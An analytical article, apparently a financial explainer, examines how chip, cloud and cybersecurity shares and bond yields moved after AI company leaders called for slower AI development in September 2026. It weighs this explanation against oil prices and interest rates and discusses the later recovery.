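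| | Alphabet | almost +2% | +3.1% |
| Business software | Adobe | | +5.3% |
| | Intuit | | +5.5% |
| | Autodesk | | +7.8% |

Optical companies fell the most. Corning lost 13.69%, according to 第一财经's *美股收跌* (2026), almost exactly as much as on 1 July. Ciena, which makes network equipment, fell more than 8%, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评*. These companies sell the cables, lasers and other parts that carry data between processors. 金融界 explains that more data has to pass between processors as more of them work together in one cluster, so optical suppliers depend on clusters continuing to grow.

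Shares in the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise rose 12.2% on Friday and fell 10.8% on Monday, ending about where they had closed on Thursday.

Among the large chip companies, Intel closed down 5.59%, Broadcom 4.77% and AMD 4.40% (정, 2026, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*). Nvidia fell less than any of them but pulled the market down more than any other share because of its size (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier after*, Associated Press). News reports tend to pick out the biggest movers, so the fall in SOX is a fairer guide to chip shares in general than the largest losses in the table.

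Some of these figures changed during the day. Marvell was down nearly 9% in the first minutes of trading, according to 第一财经's *费城半导体指数大跌近6%* (2026). In the late morning, Fortune reported that Intel, AMD and Marvell were each down between 5% and 6%. By the close, AMD's loss had narrowed slightly, while Marvell's had widened to 7.3%.

Chip shares as a group hardly recovered. Eleven minutes after the opening, SOX was down 6% at 11,114.65, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026), and it closed down 5.86%. The Nasdaq Composite was down 1.3% early in the day but closed only 0.6% lower, as Choe reported. Much of that improvement probably came from the hyperscalers, because Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft added to their morning gains and Amazon reduced its loss. An index of the Magnificent 7, which includes Nvidia as well as the four hyperscalers, closed up 0.07%.

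Business software shares rose more than those of the hyperscalers. Choe writes that Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe had tumbled earlier because investors feared that AI-powered competitors would undercut them. If AI improves more slowly, such companies have longer to adapt, so a slowdown helps them regardless of spending on data centres. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, although the index closed 0.5% lower. Xinhua reported that the index's technology sector lost 1.67%, while communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%.

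Companies that rent out computing power but lack a hyperscaler's cash did badly. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, lost more than 9% over Monday and Tuesday, according to The Business Times. Oracle, a software company that also rents out AI data centres, fell as much as 6.1% during Monday's trading before recovering to a loss of about 4%, according to 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫，美光跌超7%，英伟达跌超3%* (2026). Oracle had also begun a new round of layoffs, so the slowdown call may not have been the only reason for its fall. SpaceX, which gets part of its business from AI, closed 2% lower.

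### Seoul, Tokyo and Europe

South Korea's two big memory chip makers fell before New York opened. SK Hynix closed 6.35% lower in Seoul and Samsung Electronics 4.05% lower, while the Kospi lost 3.26%, according to *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (Lee, 2026). Foreign investors sold a net 3.29 trillion won (about $2.4 billion) of shares, and small Korean investors bought a net 2.97 trillion won.

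The 6.35% fall in Seoul and the 7.6% fall in New York are for the same company's shares, reacting to the same weekend's news, so they can't be added together. The selling in Seoul began before Amodei's essay. *코스피 '6700선' 붕괴⋯AI 속도조절론·美 금리 '겹악재'* (성, 2026) reports that Lee Kyung-min of Daishin Securities said the remarks had abruptly chilled the mood towards chip shares, but also noted that foreigners had now sold for four sessions in a row. It adds that the Kospi had already dropped 1.76% on the Friday.

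Doosan Enerbility, a Korean maker of power plant equipment, lost 4.2%, while three large Korean banks gained between 1.5% and 2.2%. Japan had a similar divide. The Nikkei 225, which is heavily weighted towards a few expensive technology shares, fell 0.81% to its lowest close since 30 July, but the broader Topix rose 0.74%, helped by banks, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026).

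SoftBank, the Japanese group that has invested heavily in OpenAI, closed 10.7% lower in Tokyo. The fall is a poor measure of how much the slowdown call worried investors, because Altman had also ruled out an OpenAI stock-market listing in 2026. SoftBank would therefore have to wait longer to cash in its stake, whether or not AI development slowed. Analysts quoted by Xinhua linked the fall to the delayed listing.

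The available figures for other Asian companies are intraday. AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026) lists falls of 9.8% for the memory maker Kioxia, 3.7% for Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking machines, and 1.2% for TSMC. It also lists a 13.2% fall for SoftBank, clearly larger than its loss at the close, so the others may have recovered somewhat too. TSMC's US-listed shares were down 3.4% just after the New York opening.

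Two leading European AI companies that also trade in New York fell further than Nvidia there. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML closed more than 7% lower, and the British chip designer Arm closed 9.7% lower.

### Tuesday

The pattern briefly reversed on Tuesday morning. Two minutes after the opening, Nvidia was up 0.92%, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were down between 0.38% and 0.63%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股“科技七巨头”盘初普跌，苹果跌0.52%，谷歌跌0.41%* (2026). These moves were small, and prices this early in the day can change quickly. A 0.4% loss would have erased only a fraction of Alphabet's Monday gain.

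SOX seems to have changed little over Tuesday as a whole. Monday's early reading of 11,114.65, down 6%, implies a Friday close of about 11,820. The index ended Monday down 5.86%, which implies a close of about 11,130. On Wednesday it stood at 11,409.91, up 2%, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨2%，英伟达股价上涨2.11%* (2026), which implies a Tuesday close of about 11,190. Tuesday's gain would then be about 0.5%, but the percentages are rounded, so the index may have fallen instead.

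Chip shares took almost all of their two-day loss on Monday. Lam Research, for example, closed more than 8% lower that day and lost just over 9% across both days.

### Why slower progress could help the biggest spenders

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg on Monday. He argued that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand if AI keeps improving exponentially. If progress slows, he predicted, "they'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have."

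Hyperscalers' revenue could keep growing for a while, because customers would still be filling the existing data centres. Their capital spending would fall, which would increase their free cash flow. But Nvidia and other suppliers would lose revenue they had expected.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A cloud company takes in 150 in cash from operations and spends 140 on capital investment, of which 100 goes to one chip supplier. It then cuts all its capital spending by 30%.

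| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's cash from operations | 150 | 150 |
| Cloud company's capital spending | 140 | 98 |
| Cloud company's free cash flow | 10 | 52 |
| Chip supplier's sales to the cloud company | 100 | 70 |

The cloud company's free cash flow rises more than fivefold, because it had been spending nearly everything it earned. The supplier loses 30 in sales, and builders and the makers of power and cooling equipment lose the other 12.

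The supplier's profit falls by a larger percentage than its sales because some of its costs are fixed. Suppose it has sales of 100, fixed costs of 30, such as research, and another 30 of costs that rise and fall with sales. Its profit is 100 − 60 = 40. If the customer's 30% cut reduces the supplier's sales to 70, its variable costs drop to 21 and its profit falls by more than half, to 70 − 51 = 19.

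Companies that sell machines to chip factories are even more exposed, because a factory buys new machines mainly to expand. Suppose a factory that can make 100 chips plans to buy machines to make 20 more. If it now expects to sell only 110, it needs machines for only 10 more, and the machine maker loses half its order even though chip sales are still growing. This would explain why Lam Research, ASML and Applied Materials all fell at least twice as far as Nvidia on Monday.

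Alphabet's real figures are close to those in the example. If it had spent 30% less on capital projects in the second quarter, its free cash flow would have been about $7.7 billion instead of minus $5.8 billion. Investors had worried in July about how long Alphabet could keep spending at this rate, so they welcomed a reason for it to spend less.

Luria compared the situation to Amazon's after the pandemic, when the company cut back on building warehouses but kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged.

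Luria counts CoreWeave among the losers, along with Nvidia, as sellers of the "picks and shovels" of the AI boom, even though CoreWeave buys chips too and could stop building. The phrase comes from the gold rushes, when people who sold tools often did better than those who dug. Large customers rent from neoclouds such as CoreWeave partly because they lack enough capacity of their own. If that shortage ends, they have less reason to sign new contracts, and the neocloud still owes interest on its loans. Adam Crisafulli of the advisory firm Vital Knowledge also said that "pick and shovel" shares had fallen most in early trading, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

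### Where Luria's argument could fail

The example's weakest assumption is that the cloud company's cash from operations stays at 150, because the AI developers who might slow down are also large customers of the cloud companies. OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on computing by 2030, and Anthropic had signed computing agreements worth $517 billion in eleven months, according to 证券时报's *刚刚，暴跌11%，超级巨头利空突袭，日韩股市大跌* (2026). If the developers need less than this, the companies that built data centres for them lose rent. Other customers might also spend less on cloud services if new models gave them fewer reasons to adopt AI.

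In the example, the cloud company's cash from operations can fall by 42, or 28%, before its free cash flow drops below the original figure. If cash from operations fell from 150 to 130, free cash flow would be 32, still three times the original. If it fell to 100, free cash flow would be only 2, and the cloud company would be worse off along with its supplier. The argument therefore holds only if any loss of demand is moderate.

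More free cash flow also doesn't necessarily make a company more valuable. A company that gives up a good investment has more cash this year but less profit later. Cutting 42 of spending benefits shareholders only if that spending would have returned less than 42 in present value. If Luria's argument explains the rise in Alphabet and Meta shares, some investors must have thought that part of the planned spending was a bad investment, which fits the worries of July.

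The Amazon comparison also has limits. Amazon's warehouses stayed useful because people kept ordering parcels, and warehouses last for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated much sooner. A hyperscaler can therefore rely on its existing data centres for some years, but not indefinitely. Slower progress would extend that period because older chips would remain good enough for longer.

It may also be hard for one company to stop building alone, because customers who need more computing power may move from, say, Microsoft to Alphabet if only Microsoft stops. Some spending would continue for a while anyway. 金融界 points out that data centre owners often order transformers and gas turbines several years in advance, so a slowdown would reach the makers of power equipment later than the makers of chips.

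Monday's prices fit the argument well for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but not for Amazon, which Luria named as one of the companies that could stop building. Amazon's renting of computing power to AI developers doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Alphabet also rents to them and its shares rose the most of the four. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising and would lose little if the developers cut back. Other news that day, such as the rise in oil prices, may have hurt Amazon's large retail and delivery business.

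### Would slower models mean fewer chips?

The fall in chip shares could be justified only if a slowdown affected data-centre budgets. A developer's release schedule influences a hyperscaler's capital spending through several steps, which 金融界 examines.

The mildest slowdown would be a later release. A developer might finish a model in October but hold it back until December for more safety tests. Revenue from the model would arrive two months late, but the developer would have little reason to buy fewer chips, because it would already have used the computing power for training and the tests would need more.

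Developers might also train large models less often, but this need not reduce demand for chips. A company that trains four models a year on 100,000 processors each could switch to two on 200,000 each. If each training run takes the same time, the company uses as much computing power as before. The number of models released is therefore a bad guide to chip sales, and investors would need to know the total computing power used in a year.

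A fall in that total would hurt the makers of processors and their memory first, and then the optical suppliers. But developers and their customers also need chips to run finished models. AI agents take a lot of computing power to run because they may search, use other software and check their results many times during one task. If people use agents more, that could make up for some of the demand lost from training.

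Only a cut in the hyperscalers' capital spending would directly threaten the whole supply chain, and 金融界 saw no sign of one on 15 September. Amodei had asked for more time for safety work and said explicitly that he was not asking for a halt to training, so his proposal was closest to the mildest case. The losses in chip shares make more sense as a bet that a slowdown might go further than he proposed.

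### Ives, and other optimists

The technology analyst Dan Ives doubted that spending was in danger. He wrote on X on Monday that investors should "see around the corner". He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, software companies, Meta and other model developers could use the time to catch up. He also noted that China was not slowing down. The Chinese developer Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

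Luria and Ives both give investors a reason to buy Meta: Luria's is that it could spend less, and Ives's is that it could catch up with its rivals. They disagree about the chipmakers. If Ives is right, orders from companies catching up would replace at least some of those lost from the leaders, and Nvidia's shares had no good reason to fall. Investors weren't convinced on Monday, but one day's prices aren't enough to tell who was right.

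His argument is strongest if only OpenAI and Anthropic slow down. But the heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceX had also backed Amodei. The common limits Amodei proposed would require the other American frontier companies to slow down too, leaving China as the main exception. Z.AI's $5 billion is about a ninth of what Alphabet alone spent in the second quarter. American suppliers also benefit from Chinese spending only to the extent that export rules let them sell there.

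Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allianz Global Investors, expected some short-term pressure but no lasting damage to the case for AI shares. He told 证券时报 that he wasn't sure other companies would accept the industry's current ranking and slow down voluntarily. A company in fifth place has more to lose from a freeze than the leader does. Ives made a similar point, but Tan's relies less on China.

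Park Sang-hyun of iM Securities in Seoul interpreted the essay in the opposite way from most sellers. He argues that people are calling for a slowdown because AI is growing faster than expected (윤, 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스 'AI 속도조절론' 비껴가나⋯코스피 약보합*). Amodei had given faster progress as his first reason. Fast progress is good for chip sales unless someone slows it, so Park's reading depends on the call having little effect. Samsung and SK Hynix were each up about half a percent when he was quoted on Tuesday morning, despite the heavy losses in New York overnight.

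### Luria doubted that anyone was slowing down

Luria described what would happen if AI progress slowed, but he doubted it would. He told Roytburg that the laboratories had not announced a moratorium on training. In his view, either everybody races ahead or everybody agrees to slow down. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said.

Anthropic's computing contracts support his view. The company had promised to let in outside evaluators, but it had not announced any cut to its $517 billion of computing agreements. If it expected to need much less computing power, it would have good reason to renegotiate them.

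Chip shares could still fall if investors came to think a slowdown was a little more likely, even if they didn't expect one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real cut in data centre spending would take 40% off the price of a chip share, and that investors raise their estimate of its probability from 5% to 20%. If the share is worth 100 without a cut and 60 with one, its fair price drops from 98 to 92, or about 6%, even though these investors still see an 80% chance that spending will continue as planned. SOX fell by roughly 6% on Monday.

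## Did the warnings cause the fall, or did oil and interest rates?

The warnings probably caused most of the fall in chip shares on Monday 14 September, but only between a third and just over half of the Nasdaq 100's two-day loss. "Everything investors dislike is happening at once," Roytburg wrote that morning. Oil prices and bond yields were also rising, and traders expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates that Wednesday.

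### Oil, inflation and bond yields

Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, climbed above $108 a barrel on Monday morning after the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, stepped up their attacks and Saudi Arabia shut down an important pipeline. APA reported that the price eased after President Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine were willing to stop attacking each other's energy facilities. Brent settled at $105.68, up from about $72 in early July.

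Expensive oil adds to inflation, and Friday's consumer price report had already shown that inflation was high. On Monday traders put the chance of a rate rise on Wednesday at 88%, according to Xinhua. The rise would be the first in three years.

Bond yields also rose. The yield on a 10-year Treasury, the yearly return from lending to the US government for ten years, passed 5% on Monday for the first time since 2023, according to *US stocks slip after oil prices and the bond market crank up* (Choe, 2026). It was back at 4.97% late in the day. The 30-year yield reached 5.38%.

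Investors already knew much of this by Monday. Brent had risen by almost $34 since early July, but only $1.07 of that came on Monday. The inflation report came out before trading began on Friday, and the Nasdaq 100 still rose that day. Share prices react mainly to new information, so an oil price that was already high is a weak explanation for a sudden fall. The yield's rise past 5% was new, but partly symbolic, because borrowing at 5.00% costs hardly more than borrowing at 4.95%.

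### How a higher yield lowers share prices

A share is a claim on future profits. To value a distant profit, investors work out how much money they would have to invest today to end up with the same amount:

value today = profit ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here n is the number of years until the profit arrives and r is the yearly return investors demand. If safe government bonds pay more, investors demand more from risky shares, so r goes up.

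Suppose r rises from 8% to 8.1%. A profit of $100 due in one year is then worth $92.51 instead of $92.59, a loss of 0.1%. A profit of $100 due in 20 years is worth $21.06 instead of $21.45, a loss of 1.8%. Higher yields therefore do the most damage to the value of companies whose profits are mostly far in the future, including many AI companies.

SOX, the index of chip shares, lost 5.86% on Monday. Even if its companies' entire value came from profits 20 years away, the interest rate used to discount those profits would have to rise by about a third of a percentage point to cause that loss. Such a one-day rise would be extraordinary for the 10-year Treasury yield and would have hurt nearly all other shares badly, but the S&P 500 fell only 0.48%.

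### Estimating an abnormal return

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news from the general movement of the market. They first measure how a share usually responds to the market, often over about a year of daily prices. From this they calculate how much the share should have moved on the day of the news, and subtract that from its actual movement. The remainder is the abnormal return:

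abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average daily gain when the market doesn't move, which is usually small enough to ignore for a single day.

The table applies this to Monday's closing prices, with the S&P 500 as the market. The β values are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for each kind of share.

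| | Actual return | Assumed β | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | −5.86% | 2.0 | −0.96% | −4.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | 1.8 | −0.9% | −2.5% |
| Microsoft | +2.0% | 1.0 | −0.5% | +2.5% |
| Alphabet | +3.1% | 1.1 | −0.5% | +3.6% |

The exact values of β make little difference. With a β of 3, Nvidia's abnormal return would still be −2.0%. Nvidia's β would have to be about 7 for the market's fall to explain its whole loss. Alphabet rose on a day when the market fell, which no positive β can explain.

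Nvidia pulled the S&P 500 down more than any other share, so the market return in the formula already includes some of the effect of the AI news. Subtracting that return understates the effect. If other news alone had lowered the market by 0.2%, for example, Nvidia's abnormal return would be −3.0%.

A proper event study also compares the abnormal return with the usual size of the share's daily movements. In July SOX closed at least 4% up or down on nearly half of trading days. If its daily movements followed a bell curve, their standard deviation (a measure of typical size) was a little under 6%. An abnormal return of −4.9% is less than one standard deviation, so it isn't unusual by that measure. July was exceptionally volatile, and Monday's fall would stand out more against a longer period, but its size alone can't prove that the essay caused it.

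### Oil and yields don't explain which shares rose

Which stocks rose and which fell is better evidence of the cause than how far they moved. Higher yields reduce the value of future profits at Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and higher oil prices help none of them. A shock from oil or yields alone should therefore have pushed all three stocks down, perhaps by different amounts, but Alphabet rose 3.1%.

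Oil and interest rates explain the rise in cybersecurity shares even less well. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta gained between 12% and 14% on Monday, APA reported. Amodei had just warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year, which could have given investors a reason to pay more for companies that protect computers from hackers.

Brent also fell back during Monday's trading, from above $108 to $105.68. If expensive oil had been driving chip shares down, they should have recovered some of their losses as oil fell, but SOX hardly recovered.

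Tuesday is a rough comparison, because oil and yields rose again without another equally significant call for a slowdown. By 10.30 a.m. the 10-year yield had risen from 4.97% to 5.01%, and Brent was up 1.7% at $107.49. Choe lists some of the sharpest losses among companies that depend on customers having spare cash, such as the restaurant chain Chipotle (down 4.8%) and the discount retailer Dollar Tree (down 3.9%). Nvidia rose 0.8% and AMD 3%. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, gained 1.5% after losing 8.6% on Monday. Shares often recover a little the day after a sharp fall, which may have hidden some of the damage from higher yields. Still, chip shares clearly don't always fall when oil and yields rise.

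The best case for interest rates as the main cause is that AI companies were borrowing heavily, so higher yields might force them to build fewer data centres. Chip shares would then fall and Alphabet's might rise, for the reasons Luria gave. This could explain part of CoreWeave's loss. But it doesn't explain why chip shares fell so far on Monday and then steadied on Tuesday, when yields were higher, or why cybersecurity shares moved as they did.

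Sector figures can also overstate the effect of oil and interest rates. Industrial companies in the S&P 500 lost 1.44% on Monday, almost as much as technology companies. But the industrial sector includes GE Vernova, whose shares had risen with data centres' demand for electricity, so the AI warnings may have contributed to the sector's loss.

### How much of the index's fall did the warnings cause?

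An event study is less useful for the Nasdaq 100 than for a single share, because the index makes up so much of the US market that little is left to compare it with. The Dow contains less technology, so its 0.29% fall on Monday gives a rough idea of the effect of oil and yields alone. If oil and yields lowered the Nasdaq 100 by the same amount, the warnings caused the other 0.53 percentage points of its 0.82% loss.

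On Tuesday the two indexes fell by almost the same percentage and chip shares held steady, so oil and yields probably caused most of that day's loss. The warnings' share of the two-day loss is then

0.53 ÷ 1.47 = 36%.

If the warnings caused all of Monday's loss and none of Tuesday's, their share is 0.82 ÷ 1.47, or 56%. Even the lower figure is too high if the companies in the Nasdaq 100 are more sensitive to yields than those in the Dow. It is too low if some investors took until Tuesday to react to the essay. Both figures are net effects, because the warnings seem to have raised the share prices of some large companies in the index and lowered those of others.

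Monday's price change alone can't show whether the warnings caused the fall, because it combines the effects of oil, yields, the essay and chance. Researchers normally deal with this by averaging over many similar events, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. They can't do that here because the heads of four AI companies had called for slower development on only one weekend.

The essay wasn't the only AI news. Altman had also ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026, and Friday's report that he might slow OpenAI's work may have led some investors to sell before the essay appeared. If so, Monday's prices would understate the full effect. The shocks may also have strengthened each other, since an investor already nervous about a 5% yield is probably more willing to sell an expensive chip share.

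### Were investors afraid for humanity or for data-centre budgets?

Even if the warnings moved share prices, investors need not have been thinking about human extinction. Extinction would make Alphabet's shares as worthless as Nvidia's. It would also make bonds worthless, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. An investor who becomes more afraid of extinction therefore has no reason to sell Nvidia and buy Alphabet. A change in how much investors expected companies to spend on chips explains Monday's split much better.

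The rise in cybersecurity shares suggests that investors took one of the dangers Amodei warned about seriously. But companies would survive a wave of AI hacking, and they would pay for protection against it.

Timothy Arcuri, a chip analyst at the bank UBS, called the debate a new and considerable risk for the industry. He didn't expect a massive slowdown, because the leading AI developers had only recently started large new infrastructure projects. But he worried that the chip companies could meet investors' expectations only if data centre construction went extremely well.

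Chow and colleagues give further reasons why share prices are a poor guide to beliefs about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The company that builds it may not be listed, and in September 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was. A government might seize the profits. Very fast growth would also raise interest rates, which would lower the present value of the profits it brings. They recommend looking instead at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

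### How a risk of extinction would raise interest rates

People who think they may not live to use their savings save less and borrow more, which lets lenders charge a higher interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish illustrated this with a loan in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In their example, there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out within a year, and everyone's income stays the same if it doesn't. Someone who borrows $10 at 0% interest expects to repay only $5, because half the time nobody is left to repay. Borrowing remains a bargain until the interest rate reaches 100%, when the borrower owes $20 and expects to repay $10.

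The same reasoning works for small risks. If the real rate would be r₀ without any danger, and p is the yearly probability of extinction, then

1 + r = (1 + r₀) ÷ (1 − p).

If r₀ is 2% and p is 1%, the real rate is about 3.0% (1.02 ÷ 0.99 = 1.0303), so a yearly risk of 1% adds roughly one percentage point.

Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. If all investors suddenly went from seeing no risk to seeing a 10% risk, the 10-year real rate would rise by about 1.1 points, from 2% to 3.1%. A bond that pays out in ten years would lose 10% of its value, because there would be a 10% chance that nobody was alive to collect the money.

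Fast economic growth raises real rates as well. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now. The standard formula, called the Ramsey rule, covers both effects:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

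Interest rates are therefore a useful sign that investors expect an enormous change, but a very poor sign of whether they expect it to be good or bad. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues used a simple model of the economy with a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. They assumed a 15% chance that it would wipe out humanity and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. Raising the probability of extinction from 0% to 100% only moved the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%.

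The actual 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

The evidence for the theory is stronger for growth than for extinction. Using data from inflation-linked bonds in several countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of expected growth. For extinction, they had to rely on studies of individuals, such as one in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. That supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it doesn't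 show how the risk of human extinction affects bond markets.

The growth argument has critics too. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In the model, the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Everyone else still wants safe savings, and their demand keeps bond yields low.

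### Did fear of extinction raise yields in September?

The rise in yields on the Monday after the warnings is very weak evidence that investors had become more afraid of extinction, although the theory predicts that such fear would raise yields. The 10-year yield is a nominal rate, so it includes compensation for inflation, which oil was pushing up. Yields had been climbing faster since February, when the war with Iran began. They also kept rising after AI shares recovered, and the 10-year yield reached 5.108% on 23 September, according to International Business Times' *Bond Yields Rose To a 19-Year High As Selloff Continues. Stocks Retreated* (2026).

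A warning and a call to slow down should also have opposite effects on yields, and the two effects might have cancelled out. Real rates should rise if investors believed the warning, but fall if they believed the companies would slow down, because investors would then expect less danger and slower growth.

Even a real change in investors' beliefs could move yields too little to detect. Suppose the weekend's warnings had persuaded investors to raise their estimate of extinction risk over ten years by one percentage point, which would be a large change. By the formula above, the 10-year real rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. News about oil or the Federal Reserve can easily move yields that much.

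### What yields did around earlier AI news

In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi avoided the problem of a single date by studying 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model between November 2022 and December 2025. They measured the total change in US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after it, then did the same with 30 days on each side. Starting before the release matters because outside experts sometimes get to try a model before the public does.

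To test whether chance could explain the results, they also measured the yields around 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year.

Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one, so the evidence is fairly good only for the shorter window.

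Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate the releases that suggested faster AI progress from the rest. Forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 and did not clearly change around the other 13.

The simple theory predicts the opposite, since news of faster AI should raise real rates whether investors hope for riches or fear extinction. Taken literally, the model that Andrews and Farboodi use implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in probability adds up to almost 3 points a year, which is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi treat it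 with caution.

Other economists, including Maresca, have proposed less dramatic explanations. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth could lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of insurance against a US government default, which is some evidence against this explanation. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell after the release of closed models but rose after the release of open ones, which anyone can download. An average over both kinds of release may therefore hide these opposite movements.

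One of their tests compares the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries. Both would become worthless if humanity died out, so a change in the risk of extinction alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. Around the model releases, the ratio changed for bonds with many years left to maturity. Something other than the probability of an extreme outcome must have changed too, possibly expected inflation.

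Andrews and Farboodi also checked the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares, and found no clear reaction to the releases in either. Their windows cover weeks, so this result can't be fairly compared with Nvidia's 3.4% fall on a single day, 14 September. But investors usually learn little about next year's chip orders from a new model, whereas the slowdown call gave them reason to doubt those orders.

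## What turned the market round, and which shares led the recovery?

By the close on Thursday 17 September, cheaper oil, a calm response to the Federal Reserve and signs of continued AI spending had lifted the Nasdaq 100 back above its level before Amodei's essay. Meta's shares jumped 11% the following Monday, largely on enthusiasm for its new AI assistant, Muse, which probably helped lift the index to a record. Muse is usually credited with the rebound, but the index had made up its loss before Meta's shares jumped.

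### The index from 16 to 25 September

The table includes the Dow Jones Industrial Average for comparison. The Nasdaq 100 closes for 21 and 23 September are calculated from the 22 September close and the daily percentage changes.

| Date | Nasdaq 100 close | Change on the day | Change since 15 September | Dow, change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 15 September | 28,938 | −0.65% | – | −0.63% |
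| Wednesday 16 September | 28,945.06 | +0.02% | +0.02% | −1.21% |
| Thursday 17 September | 29,442.12 | +1.72% | +1.7% | +0.61% |
| Friday 18 September | 29,644.17 | +0.67% | +2.4% | −0.18% |
| Monday 21 September | about 30,480 | +2.8% | +5.3% | +0.71% |
| Tuesday 22 September | 30,732.40 | +0.82% | +6.2% | −0.36% |
| Wednesday 23 September | about 30,470 | −0.85% | +5.3% | |

Thursday's close was 74 points above the 29,368.44 at which the index had stood before the essay.

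The following Monday, the Nasdaq Composite closed at 27,122.09, its first record close since 2 June, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026). Late on Tuesday the Nasdaq 100 reached a record 30,770, BÖRSE ONLINE reported. It was the index's first record since early June, according to 董.

The week's rise ended on Wednesday, when the Nasdaq 100 lost 0.85% as bond yields rose again. The Business Times reported that the Nasdaq gained 2% over the week, almost certainly referring to the Composite. The Composite had risen 2.26% on Monday, so it finished the week slightly below Monday's close. The Nasdaq 100 had risen somewhat more than the Composite on Monday, and probably ended the week between 30,200 and 30,500.

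### The Federal Reserve raises interest rates

On Wednesday 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4.00%. Inflation was well above the Fed's 2% target, partly because energy was expensive, according to *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023* (Revell, 2026).

Investors had expected the interest-rate rise, so they learned more from the unanimous vote and the outlook. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics took remarks by Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, as a signal of another rise before the end of the year, and he expected a third early in 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks slip after the Fed hikes interest rates* (2026) also mentions the hint of further increases. Shares had been rising that day because oil prices were falling, but the S&P 500 finished 0.45% lower and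 the Dow lost 1.21%. The Nasdaq 100 closed slightly higher.

By Thursday investors saw the Fed's decision more favourably. Michael Heise, chief economist of the wealth manager HQ Trust, said the Fed was defending its credibility, according to trend's *US-Börsen gehen mit Zuwächsen aus dem Donnerstagshandel* (2026). President Trump was unlikely to welcome higher rates, so the decision reassured people who had worried the Fed might give in to him.

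A rate rise can help share prices if it lowers long-term bond yields. The Fed sets only a very short-term rate, and the yield on a 10-year bond also depends on how much inflation lenders expect over ten years. If a rate rise makes them more confident that the Fed will control inflation, they may accept a lower yield, which makes profits expected far in the future worth more today.

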